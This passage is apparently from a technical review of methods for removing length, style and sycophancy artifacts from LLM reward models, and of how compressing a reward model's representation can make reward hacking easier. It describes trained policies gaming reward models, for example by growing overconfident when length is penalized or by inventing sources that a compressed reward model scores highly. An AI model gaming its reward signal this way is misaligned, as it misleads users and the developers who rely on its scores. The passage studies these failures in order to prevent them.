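Sun and colleagues also report that suppressing the raw difference in activations, without an autoencoder, severely damaged the reward models because formatting was entangled with content. Fein and colleagues saw no such damage when they projected out length, possibly because they intervened at a different layer. A change to the final embedding only adjusts the weights of a linear head, while a change to an early layer passes through the rest of the network, which can amplify it.

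The edit replaces the network's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and reconstruction alone shifted scores by about 0.7 to 1.1 points in the layers used. Part of the method's effect may therefore come from what the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

### Learning several edits and choosing among them

Both of these methods require a developer to know which artifact matters. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) prepares edits in advance for seven properties: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. It then chooses among them automatically for each new dataset.

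The method starts with a top-K encoder trained on the differences between chosen and rejected embeddings. For an embedding with 4,096 coordinates, the encoder has 256 features, of which 128 can be active. Training uses two kinds of evidence to assign a feature to each of the seven properties, so researchers don't have to work out afterward what those features represent, as they would with an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The length feature, for example, has to track the difference in word count between real responses, and it has to rise when a language model lengthens a response and fall when it shortens one.

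A separate feature captures side effects common to all the rewrites, such as tidier grammar, so that they are not included in the feature for length or confidence. No edit uses the separate feature.

The encoder only serves to find directions, and the reward model keeps its full embedding. For a property with activation z, the direction is the covariance between embedding and activation:

C = Cov(h, z)

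The edit then changes the reward head:

w′ = w − λ (w·C / C·C) C

This is the earlier projection with C in place of p and λ in place of α. At λ = 1, the new score has zero covariance with z.

Liu and colleagues set λ by testing values up to 2 and choosing the one that changes scores most while lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by no more than 2 points. Because the change in scores is proportional to λ, this always selects the largest tested value within that accuracy limit, even if a weaker edit would remove the bias.

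For a new dataset, they rank the properties by how strongly the original score varies with each one and, separately, by how much each edit would change the scores. They add the two ranks and apply either the top edit or a combination of up to four, with the same 2-point budget for the combination. This requires no preference labels for the new dataset.

### What the edits improved

They tested five reward models on RM-Bench's hard pairs, on JudgeBiasBench, which covers seven superficial biases, and on 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred the shorter response. They also fine-tuned these models on RRM's augmented pairs and, separately, on the rewrites used to train the encoder. The table gives average accuracy.

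| Method | RM-Bench, hard | Arena conflicts | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Fine-tuned, RRM pairs | 56.8% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
| Fine-tuned, rewrites | 54.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% |
| One edit | 58.7% | 48.5% | 73.0% |
| Up to four edits | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

Multiple edits improved accuracy by averages of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, more than either kind of fine-tuning. But RRM did better on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models.

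The gains were larger with labeled features. When Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder and picked the best-matching feature for each property afterward, the gains fell to 5.0, 7.4 and 1.1 points. Keeping the labeled features but leaving out the one for rewriting side effects reduced the gains to about 6.7, 15.3 and 6.1 points, though one of the five models did better without it on all three tests.

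The choice of direction mattered even more. A single edit using the covariance direction produced gains of 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points, while a single edit using the direction the autoencoder uses to represent the property produced gains of about half a point each. One reason may be that the covariance direction includes everything that tends to accompany the property. An edit meant to remove length could then also remove formatting, and perhaps some of the detail that makes long answers useful.

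The gains from multiple edits fell to 5.6, 7.4 and 1.7 points with a sparser code, in which a quarter of the features were active instead of half.

### Tests in which style is always wrong

In the Arena test, the preferred response is always the shorter one, so a reward model that preferred shorter responses would score 100%. Similarly, the correct response in RM-Bench's hard pairs always has the plainer style. An edit can therefore raise a model's score on these tests by either removing a bias or reversing it.

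Some of the gains come from reversing the model's reliance on an artifact, not just removing it. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the length edit improved accuracy on the Arena test by 4.0 points at λ = 1, where it removes the model's reliance on the length direction. A stronger edit, within the accuracy budget, improved it by 16.4 points. Above λ = 1, the reward model scores that direction with the opposite sign, so most of the 16.4-point gain reflects a new preference for short responses. Across all five models, though, a single edit at λ = 1 gained 12.6 of the 15.7 points.

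The 2-point budget limits the damage elsewhere, but an edit can stay within it and still substantially reduce accuracy on some pairs. Suppose the longer response is better in 60 of 100 pairs and the shorter one in the other 40. If an edit raises accuracy from 30% to 48% on the 40 pairs and lowers it from 90% to 76% on the 60, overall accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, despite the 14-point loss on the more common kind of pair. Testing on pairs in which the longer response is better would detect this loss. Liu and colleagues do not report such a test, results on a general benchmark such as RewardBench 2, or a comparison with other ways of editing a reward model.

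Choosing edits without labels has a related weakness. If the longer answers in a dataset really are better, a good reward model's scores would also vary strongly with length, and the method could choose the length edit for that reason.

Results from trained policies are more informative. Liu and colleagues trained two small language models against a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model, with and without the edits. They then had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the quality of responses to 100 new prompts from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore length and formatting.

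| Policy and reward model | Quality | Needlessly wordy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 4.29 | 74% | 331 |
| Qwen, edited | 4.53 | 58% | 285 |
| Llama, original | 4.02 | 70% | 318 |
| Llama, edited | 4.01 | 55% | 291 |

The edits made responses less wordy without reducing their quality. Sycophancy also fell, from 8% to 4% of responses for Qwen and from 11% to 3% for Llama, but with 100 prompts these drops amount to four and eight responses. The Mistral model had gained the most from editing on the Arena test and JudgeBiasBench, so other reward models may benefit less.

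A policy can also respond to the removal of one artifact by exploiting another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against Skywork-Llama with a penalty for each extra token. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of responses, including ranking accuracy, can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the policy to a different artifact. Detecting the shift requires measuring other properties of the trained policy's responses. Liu and colleagues had Claude rate unsupported confidence as well as wordiness and sycophancy, but they do not report those ratings.

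## Separating artifacts from content during training

Editing a trained reward model can only use what the network has already learned. Other methods change the training. Some split the representation into a part for content and a part for artifacts, and others penalize the reward model for depending on an artifact. Both need a signal that distinguishes the artifact from the content. This signal can be a measurement of the artifact, a difference between datasets or annotators, the prompt, or the preference labels alone.

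ODIN, a 2024 method, splits the reward head into a quality component and a length component, and penalizes the correlation between the reward and length. In a re-run on math problems in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, ODIN ranked 68.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary reward model, so it did not reduce accuracy there. But ODIN deals only with length, and correlation detects only linear relationships. A score that rises with length up to the average and then falls equally fast can have zero correlation with length even though it depends only on length.

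### Splitting the embedding with labels alone

CausalRM, the method that *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* introduces, aims to separate artifacts that nobody has named. It turns the embedding h into two noisy codes, built in the same way as InfoRM's. The "causal" code has 128 coordinates and feeds a linear reward head. The "non-causal" code has 512 coordinates, and the reward head never sees it. The training loss is

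preference loss + 0.001 (KL_c + KL_n) + 0.001 × reconstruction error − 0.05 × adversary loss

KL_c and KL_n are the usual penalties on the information in the causal and non-causal codes. The reconstruction error measures how badly a linear decoder rebuilds h from both codes, so it discourages the network from discarding information. The adversary, another linear head, learns to predict the preference label from the non-causal code. The rest of the network learns to raise the adversary's loss, which should leave the non-causal code with no information about preferences that a linear head could use.

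This loss does not distinguish an artifact from a good reason. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the time. If the non-causal code records length, the adversary can use it, so training pushes length out of that code. The reconstruction term favors keeping length in one of the two codes, which leaves the causal code. The preference loss also falls by about 0.02 if the reward head can use length. KL_c discourages storing length in the causal code, but with a coefficient of 0.001, the code for length described in the section on InfoRM would add less than 0.002 to the loss. Training therefore pushes length, along with correctness, toward the causal code, which feeds the reward head.

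A nuisance feature such as the topic can stay in the non-causal code because it doesn't help the adversary predict the label. The loss therefore separates properties that predict the label from those that don't, as an information bottleneck does.

The adversary pushes length toward the causal code even when longer responses win only because they are more often correct. This happens because length alone still predicts the label. But the reward head can then give length zero weight, so the scores need not change.

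The paper includes a proof that the causal factors are recoverable, but the proof assumes more than CausalRM uses. It assumes several environments that differ only in their artifacts, and a causal code with the same distribution in all of them. CausalRM's training loss treats the preference pairs as a single dataset and has no term that compares environments.

### Better results than the loss explains

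The researchers built reward models on 7-billion-parameter Qwen models and compared CausalRM with InfoRM, GoalRM (which adds a contrastive training objective), and an ordinary reward model. The table shows ranking accuracy on test pairs from the training distribution and on other benchmarks. For the last two rows, the training data contained a planted phrase.

| Test | Ordinary | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
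|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, same distribution | 67.9% | 68.3% | 66.1% | 70.1% |
| Math, other benchmarks | 83.0% | 82.2% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Dialogue, same distribution | 70.6% | 71.1% | 70.8% | 72.3% |
| Dialogue, other benchmarks | 59.7% | 60.7% | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Planted phrase, same distribution | 59.2% | 62.2% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Planted phrase, other benchmarks | 53.9% | 56.9% | 57.3% | 61.2% |

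On average, CausalRM did not reduce ordinary accuracy, although the ordinary reward model did better on competition problems from the MATH dataset (60.2% versus 58.4%). A policy trained against CausalRM solved 74.0% of the math problems from the training distribution, compared with 67.8% for the ordinary reward model and 72.5% for GoalRM. Training CausalRM took 6.5 hours, compared with 6.2 for the ordinary reward model.

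The evidence on length is weaker than it looks. One test grouped correct math solutions by length and measured how much the average score varied between groups. The standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.12 for ODIN and 0.14 for InfoRM. But the groups mix solutions to different problems, so the variation, like the correlations for BNRM, shows little about how a reward model ranks two solutions to the same problem.

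In a more direct test of correctness, the researchers changed only the final answer in a math solution. When they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary reward model. The reverse edit gave similar figures. CausalRM therefore depends more on the answer than the ordinary model does. Changing only the length of a solution would show whether it also depends less on length.

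The result for the planted phrase is the hardest to reconcile with CausalRM's loss. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. Only one response has the phrase in 68% of pairs, and in 94% of those pairs it is the chosen one. The phrase carries 0.46 bits of information about the label, so using it lowers the preference loss by about 0.3, while preventing the adversary from using it lowers the total loss by less than 0.02. A reward model that fully minimized CausalRM's loss would therefore give the phrase a large bonus.

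CausalRM evidently made little use of the planted phrase. In the test data, the phrase appeared equally often in chosen and rejected responses. The ordinary reward model's accuracy on pairs from the training distribution was 11.4 points lower than without the phrase, about the drop expected if it nearly always followed the phrase. CausalRM's accuracy was only 1.7 points lower, so it must have fitted the training labels less closely than it could have. InfoRM's accuracy was only 4.0 points lower, although its training loss also favors using the phrase. Part of the reason may be that training lasted for a single pass through the data.

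Separate linear layers produce the two codes, so the adversary can affect the reward only through the reconstruction term or the embedding that both codes share. In the phrase-test ablations, removing the reconstruction term lowered the score by 0.4 points, while removing the adversary lowered it by 3.3. Removing the KL penalty on the non-causal code lowered it by 6.7 points, even though that code is not an input to the reward head. The adversary and the KL penalty therefore probably work partly by changing the shared embedding. The adversary may learn an easy cue such as the phrase early in training and remove it from the embedding before the reward head comes to depend on it. If so, the protection comes from the order in which the network learns cues. It might not last through longer training or extend to artifacts that are harder to detect, and it could also remove legitimate cues that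 are easy to learn.

In another ablation, removing the split into two codes lowered math accuracy by 4.0 points on the training distribution. Some of that drop may come from stronger compression rather than from losing the split. The figures for this version are identical to those for the InfoRM baseline, which used a KL coefficient of 0.1, 100 times CausalRM's. The researchers also report that accuracy fell when they raised CausalRM's own coefficient to 0.01.

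### What it takes to identify the content

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) ask in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* what data would make it possible to separate content from artifacts correctly. They call a set of hidden factors identifiable if the data determine it uniquely, apart from a reversible change of coordinates. Without identifiability, two representations can fit the data equally well but differ in which part is the content.

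Their first theorem assumes that the developer can measure the artifact, or something that stands in for it, such as response length. It has three main conditions:

- The hidden factors generate the text in a way that one could reverse, so the text contains all the information about them.
- The content factors are statistically independent of the measured attribute.
- The spurious factors vary enough with the attribute. Any event that depends on them must change in probability between at least two values of the attribute.

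Two values, such as "long" and "short", can be enough. But the second condition also defines what counts as content, and it can exclude good reasons for preferring a response. In the 100 pairs described earlier, the long response was correct 80 times and the short one 60 times. Correctness is therefore not independent of length, so it would count as a spurious factor under the theorem. A representation that met the theorem's standard would lose correctness, the only property that people in the example cared about.

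The second theorem uses differences between annotators instead of a measured attribute. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors, plus noise. If one annotator cares about factors 1 to 4 and another about factors 3 to 5, the method recovers factors 3 and 4, which they share. The shared factors are the true content factors only if every annotator uses all the content factors and no spurious factor influences every annotator. For example, if all annotators prefer long answers, the method mistakes length for content.

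This theorem also requires annotators' weights to point in as many independent directions as there are hidden factors. With 128 factors, the data must contain at least 128 independent patterns of preference and record who gave each judgment. Many preference datasets do not identify the annotator, and a single pooled label per pair would hide the differences between annotators that the theorem requires.

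Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a measured attribute, in a method they call CARD. CARD first trains an autoencoder to reconstruct text from content factors and spurious factors, with a penalty if the content factors depend on the attribute. It then trains a reward model on the content factors. The preference labels don't influence the split, so an artifact cannot enter the content factors just because it predicts the label.

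The recovered and true content factors predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83 (1 would be perfect) on synthetic data with 20,000 samples for each of two attribute values. The text experiments used small models, BERT to encode the text and GPT-2 to reconstruct it. In the test of sycophancy, the user suggested an answer to a question, and the training data linked the phrase "Yes, you are right." to correct responses. In the other test, reward models learned to judge whether shoe reviews were positive from data where positive reviews mentioned color and negative ones mentioned size. Ng and colleagues then weakened or reversed these links in the test data. The table shows the lowest accuracy across the test sets.

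| Reward model | Sycophancy | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Invariance penalty from *Beyond Reward Hacking* | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD was the only trained model that clearly beat random scores in both tests, but 60% is low for telling positive reviews from negative ones. Most of the improvement on shoe reviews didn't come from the split. A reward model trained on the content and spurious factors together reached 55%, 24 points higher than the ordinary one, and leaving out the spurious factors added only 5 points. The split had a larger effect on how strongly predictions depended on the color and size concepts, with a measure of that dependence falling from 0.42 to 0.15.

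### Penalizing a named artifact

DIR, the method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, keeps the embedding in one piece and penalizes information about an attribute b that the developer has named. For length, b records whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one. The objective is to maximize

I(prediction; prompt and responses) − λ I(prediction; b)

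where the prediction is which response the reward model prefers. The ordinary preference loss takes care of the first term. For the second, a small classifier learns to predict b from the difference between the two embeddings. The penalty is the average log-probability that the classifier gives to each pair's own b, minus the average it gives to values of b from other pairs. If the embeddings contain no information about length, the two averages are the same and the penalty is zero. Unlike correlation, this can detect relationships that are not straight lines. It increased training time by about a third, from 50 to 67 minutes.

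A reward model can ignore length and still make predictions that carry information about it. In the 100 pairs, a reward model that scored only correctness would prefer the long response in 40 pairs and the short response in 20, and would score the other 40 as ties. To remove all information about length from its predictions without misranking any pair, it would have to favor the short response in 30 of the 40 tied pairs. A strong enough penalty can therefore turn a reward model with no length bias into one that prefers short responses.

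The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model at different values of λ. The table shows its accuracy on RM-Bench.

| RM-Bench pairs | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Style favors the correct response | 88.9% | 74.9% |
| Style is similar | 73.6% | 71.3% |
| Style favors the wrong response | 47.9% | 64.4% |
| Average | 69.4% | 70.2% |

With the penalty at λ = 10, the gap between the first and third rows shrank from 41 points to about 10, so the reward model relied much less on style, but its accuracy on RewardBench dropped significantly. Accuracy was highest at λ = 1, so the researchers used that setting in their main experiments. That setting left most of the correlation between score and length in place, at 0.468 compared with 0.533 for an ordinary reward model.

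Policies trained against this reward model wrote somewhat shorter responses, for example averaging 679 tokens compared with the starting model's 754. Their average score on nine benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 66.2%. About three-quarters of that gain came from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, where the score rose by 23 points. Reading comprehension fell by more than 4 points. These changes are hard to attribute to length.

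To test sycophancy, the researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to part of the training data, then to the rejected responses in a test. In the three settings where the phrase usually marked the chosen response, average accuracy was 81.8% for an ordinary reward model and 86.6% for DIR. InfoRM, which uses no information about the phrase, reached 85.9%. Specifying the artifact in advance added little because the phrase was a much weaker cue here than in the CausalRM experiment, and a bottleneck can remove weak artifacts.

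DIR brought the preferences for bold text and lists to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. Its accuracy on RewardBench's chat pairs was 93.0%, compared with 98.3% for an ordinary reward model, but it was 6.5 to 8.7 points more accurate on the other three subsets. Some of that gain may come from a different base model, because several of the comparison figures match those Zhang and colleagues had published for their own reward models.

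Penalizing two artifacts at once can weaken the protection against each. With the planted phrase in 40% of the training data, accuracy on the sycophancy test was 82.6% for the ordinary model and 88.6% when DIR penalized only sycophancy. Adding a length penalty lowered DIR's accuracy to 84.4%. With the phrase in 80% of the data, adding the length penalty lowered accuracy by only about a point.

### Several shortcuts at once

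Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, designed a method called PRISM to handle a whole list of shortcuts. Each shortcut j has a feature Φⱼ, which can be a simple count, such as length, or a language model's judgment of something like tone. PRISM first measures how similar the two responses in a pair are in these features:

K = Σ αⱼ exp(−‖Φⱼ(y₁) − Φⱼ(y₂)‖² / ωⱼ²)

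The weights αⱼ add up to 1, and ωⱼ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. K is 1 when the responses match in every feature and close to 0 when they differ greatly in all of them. The loss for a pair with scores r₁ and r₂, where the first response is the preferred one, is

−log sigmoid(r₁ − r₂ − λ₁K)

so the preferred response needs a larger lead when the two responses are alike in length, tone and so on. Suppose it leads by one point and λ₁ is 1. If K is 0, the pair pulls on the scores with a strength of 0.27, as in ordinary training. If K is 1, the strength is 0.50. Training therefore concentrates on pairs in which the listed shortcuts cannot explain the choice. This is a gentler approach than DIR's, because it doesn't require the scores to be independent of length.

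PRISM also adds a penalty equal to the squared correlation between the scores and each feature within a batch of training examples. The penalty can miss nonlinear relationships, as ODIN does. Because a batch mixes prompts, the correlation can also fall without changing how responses to the same prompt are ranked.

The theory behind PRISM models a change in length or tone as an operation that leaves a response's content the same, much as rotating a point around a sphere leaves its distance from the center the same. Changes to real text rarely fit this model exactly. Ye and colleagues report that PRISM improves accuracy on preference data from outside the training distribution and produces policies that depend less on shortcuts. As with DIR, these benefits depend on the developer having listed the right features.

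### Recovering the prompt from the answer

The prompt, which every preference pair already includes, can also help separate content from artifacts. RRM uses it by pairing responses with other prompts. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, from April 2026, instead reconstructs the intent behind the prompt from the response. An answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa helps a good deal with this, while a stock opening phrase doesn't help because it is equally likely after any question. Favoring information that helps with the reconstruction should therefore favor content over artifacts that are independent of the prompt.

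However, the question about the South African president is almost as easy to reconstruct from the wrong answer, "Jacob Zuma", as from the correct one. Reconstruction can show that a response is on topic, but the reward model still has to learn from the preference labels which on-topic response is right. Training for reconstruction may also favor artifacts that depend on the prompt, since a prompt is easy to reconstruct from a response that repeats the user's mistaken claim or restates the question before answering it.

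### What each method needs

The table lists the information each method uses beyond ordinary preference labels, and the artifacts that can remain even if the method works as intended. It includes three methods from earlier sections for comparison.

| Method | Extra information | Artifacts that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | None | Those that predict the label strongly |
| CausalRM, as trained | None | Those that predict the label |
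| CausalRM, as in its proof | Several environments | Those equally common in every environment |
| ODIN | Length of each response | All except length |
| DIR | An attribute label for each pair | Those not named |
| PRISM | A measured feature for each shortcut | Those not listed |
| CARD | An attribute label for each response | Those unrelated to the attribute |
| Ng and colleagues' second theorem | Separate judgments from many annotators | Those that influence every annotator |
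| BIASREDUCER | Attribute measurements and rewritten pairs | Those outside its seven properties |
| RRM | The prompt, through responses to other prompts | Those that depend on the prompt |
| Intent reconstruction | The prompt | Those that reveal the prompt |

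## How compression can make reward hacking easier

Compression can leave some artifacts in, and it can also remove information people care about. A reward model cannot penalize a flaw that is missing from its representation.

### Two meanings of compression

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace reward hacking to compression itself. Their Proxy Compression Hypothesis starts with a true objective that depends on a rich set of features z, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. In practice, an evaluator takes its place:

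e(x, y) = C(z; x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and C is a compression operator that gives many different behaviors the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument might score the same. The hypothesis attributes reward hacking to three forces:

- **Objective compression:** C has blind spots, where true quality drops but the score stays high.
- **Optimization amplification:** training pushes the policy into these blind spots because high scores are cheaper to reach there.
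- **Evaluator–policy co-adaptation:** as the evaluator and the policy adapt to each other, they often stabilize the blind spots instead of removing them.

Artifacts are what Wang and colleagues call "survivor features". Verbosity, for instance, survives in the score because it is easier to represent than conciseness.

In this hypothesis, compression means reducing human aims to one score. Every reward model that outputs a single score does this, however large its embedding. A linear head on 4,096 coordinates discards 4,095 directions, and compressing the embedding only limits which direction the head can use. Wang and colleagues list information bottlenecks among the ways to reduce objective compression, since filtering out irrelevant signals should bring the score closer to what people want. They give no measure of how compressed an evaluator is, so the hypothesis can't be used to predict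 whether a 128-coordinate code is easier to hack than a full embedding.

### Discarded directions

Compressing embeddings can also make reward hacking easier. If P is the projection that keeps part of an embedding h, the score is w·Ph + b, where w and b are the reward head's weights and bias. Two responses with the same Ph get the same score, so a policy's responses can get worse along every discarded direction without lowering the score.

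Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed this weakness in image classifiers in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built an invertible network, which keeps all the information in an image but uses only part of its final layer to classify the image. They then combined that part of the final layer from one image with the rest of the layer from another. The resulting images looked like the second image, but the network's scores for all 1,000 classes were the same as for the first. They attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which doesn't push a network to use every relevant feature once it can predict the label. Reward models are trained with the same kind of loss.

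Making a model less sensitive to irrelevant changes can make reward hacking easier. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more likely than ordinary ones to miss changes that altered an image's true class.

But a policy has no reason to get worse along a discarded direction unless doing so helps it score higher along another.

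### A flaw that is rare in training

Suppose a policy writes three kinds of response. Some cite no source, some cite a real source that partly supports the claim, and one in 10,000 cites an invented source that fully supports it. The full embedding records both how well the source supports the claim and whether the source is invented, but the compressed embedding records only the level of support.

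| Response | Share | True quality and full score | Compressed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source | 59.99% | 0 | 0 |
| Real source | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| Invented source | 0.01% | −2 | 2 |

If the network stores both features at the same scale, support varies about 2,400 times as much as invention, so principal component analysis would drop invention first. If people always choose the better response, the compressed model still correctly ranks 99.96% of the pairs that differ in quality, compared with 100% for the full model. On a test of 2,000 such pairs, it would make less than one extra error on average.

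The next table shows what happens under optimization. For reinforcement learning, it assumes that training finds the best policy for the given KL penalty.

| Optimization | Invented sources, compressed score | Quality, compressed score | Quality, full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Best of 16 | 0.16% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Best of 8,192 | 56% | −0.68 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, τ = 0.2 | 3.5% | 0.88 | 0.99 |
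| Reinforcement learning, τ = 0.1 | 85% | −1.54 | 1.00 |

Mild optimization against either score improves quality, but strong optimization against the compressed score lowers quality below where it started. This happens because inventing a source raises the support score. If real and invented sources both scored 1, real ones would stay 4,000 times as common no matter how strong the optimization was, and quality would rise.

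The damage also depends on how rare the flaw is. In 100,000 training pairs, about 20 would include exactly one invented source, which may be enough for the full model to learn a penalty. In only 1,000 pairs, there would probably be none, so the full model would have no evidence about invented sources either. Compression therefore causes this kind of damage when a feature varies enough for the head to learn its weight but too little for the compression to keep it.

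As a remedy, Jacobsen and colleagues train the network against an adversary like CausalRM's, which pushes information about the label into the part of the representation the network uses. Their guarantee assumes that the unused part does not become more informative when the data changes. That assumption fails here because invention is relevant to about 0.02% of pairs before training, but to about a quarter of the pairs the policy produces at τ = 0.1.

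### Omitting something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a more general result about proxies that omit some of what people value. In its model, the world has L attributes, and people's utility rises with each of them. Each attribute uses up a limited resource, so raising one eventually requires lowering another. The proxy rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the others.

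Their first theorem states that if optimizing the proxy settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it would free resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

Suppose a 250-word answer contains *a* words of explanation and *b* words checking the result, and its quality is √*a* + √*b*. Initially, it has 200 words of explanation and 50 of checking, for a quality of 21.2. If the reward model scores only checking, the policy replaces explanation with checking. Quality rises to 22.4 at 125 words each, then falls to 15.8 when no explanation is left. If the reward model scores only explanation, quality falls from the start and reaches 15.8 when no checking is left.

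Keeping the wrong attribute can therefore make even the first steps of optimization harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rank attributes by sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource. In the example, an extra word of checking initially adds 0.07 to quality, while an extra word of explanation adds 0.035. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, small improvements in the proxy raise utility, as long as the optimizer does not waste resources. PCA ranks features by variance, which may be unrelated to sensitivity.

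Another of their theorems gives conditions under which optimization pushes utility below any chosen level. The conditions are that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The theorem applies whether the proxy omits one attribute or all but one, so it is not specifically an argument against compression. An uncompressed reward model almost certainly omits something too. Omitting more may bring the harm sooner, but the theorem does not establish when the harm begins. The theorem also assumes that the proxy contains only things people value, so it does not account for the benefit of removing an artifact.

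The theorem also assumes that optimization continues indefinitely, but developers can stop training early or limit how far the policy moves. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites this work among papers on limiting optimization power to reduce the risks of misspecified objectives.

### When the right subspace is known

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, analyze best-of-N selection in a linear setting where compression is ideal. Embeddings follow a multivariate normal distribution, and the true reward depends only on the part of the embedding in a subspace V. The learned reward matches the true reward in V but adds an error that depends on the part outside V. If the error has ρ² times the variance of the true reward, the selected response has an average true reward of

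σM / √(1 + ρ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and M is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. When ρ = 1, selection achieves 71% of the gain that a perfect reward model would. Projecting the embedding onto V removes the error and achieves the full gain, but Yu and colleagues note that this is impractical in general because V is unknown. Their formula also requires the parts inside and outside V to be uncorrelated, which the proof uses without stating.

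To extend the calculation to a badly chosen subspace, suppose the subspace keeps a share *a* of the variance in true reward and a share *b* of the variance in the error, and all these parts are uncorrelated. Selection then achieves *a* / √(*a* + *b*ρ²) of the possible gain. The table uses ρ = 1.

| True reward kept | Error kept | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 71% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |
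| 80% | 0% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 100% | 18% |

Compression that removes a fifth of the variance in true reward is worthwhile if it also removes all the error, but compression that removes half of each is worse than no compression.

Quality does not fall as N grows in any of these cases. In this kind of model, it falls only if the score is negatively correlated with the true reward. The reward model would then rank fewer than half of ordinary pairs correctly, so an accuracy test would reveal the problem. The compressed model in the invented-source example passes an accuracy test because the relation between score and quality reverses only for a rare kind of response, a pattern that a normal distribution cannot represent.

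### Penalizing unusual responses

Compression also protects against reward hacking when it discards a direction that represented an artifact, because the policy can no longer gain points from that artifact. For example, projecting out length slightly improved best-of-64 selection on math problems, mainly for the reward model that had relied most on length.

A penalty on unusual responses can also protect the good properties that compression discards. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the omitted attributes stay at their starting values, and the proxy matches utility at those values, then any increase in the proxy also increases utility. A penalty can approximate this condition, but only if it penalizes changes in the discarded properties. InfoRM's IBL penalty doesn't, because it measures distance in the compressed code.

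In the invented-source example, a response with an invented source is 3.3 standard deviations from the average in support and 100 in invention. A penalty of 0.1 points per standard deviation on the compressed code lowers its score from 2 to 1.67, still above the 0.88 for a real source. The same penalty on the full embedding lowers its score to about −8. A KL penalty also covers every direction, but it can be too weak. At τ = 0.1, switching entirely from real to invented sources adds a penalty of only 0.83 points and raises the reward by 1.

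Yu and colleagues designed a penalty called caution that uses the reward model's uncompressed hidden state. They train a small network to predict this state on typical responses, then subtract the network's prediction error from the score. The error should be larger for unusual responses. In their linear analysis, caution keeps the shortfall from the best available response below a limit that does not grow with N.

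Caution was tested with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that generated up to 512 answers per problem. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Accuracy | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, best N | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Reward model, N = 512 | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution, N = 512 | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
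| Caution alone, N = 512 | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

Caution reduced the damage from selecting among many answers, but on the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model's score worked even better. Some of the gain probably comes from filtering out answers in the wrong format, which Yu and colleagues mention as one of caution's effects. Caution penalizes a response equally for being unusually good or unusually bad along a discarded direction, so it can keep a discarded property near its usual level but also discourages improvement.

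### Telling the two effects apart

A higher gold score does not show whether discarding information helped. InfoRM's gold score kept rising when an ordinary reward model's fell, but *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern for a reward model designed to preserve information. That model keeps the language model's original output layer, which continues to learn to generate text while the reward head learns preferences.

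Selecting the best of up to 405 responses with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the gold score by 1.5 points with their method and by 0.5 with an ordinary reward model. In a test with smaller models, their method raised accuracy by 1.1 points on data like the training data and by 6.4 on HHH-Alignment, a different preference dataset. We would expect this if the preserved information mattered mainly for unfamiliar responses. But both their method and InfoRM also reduce overfitting, and neither comparison isolates the effect of keeping or discarding particular information.

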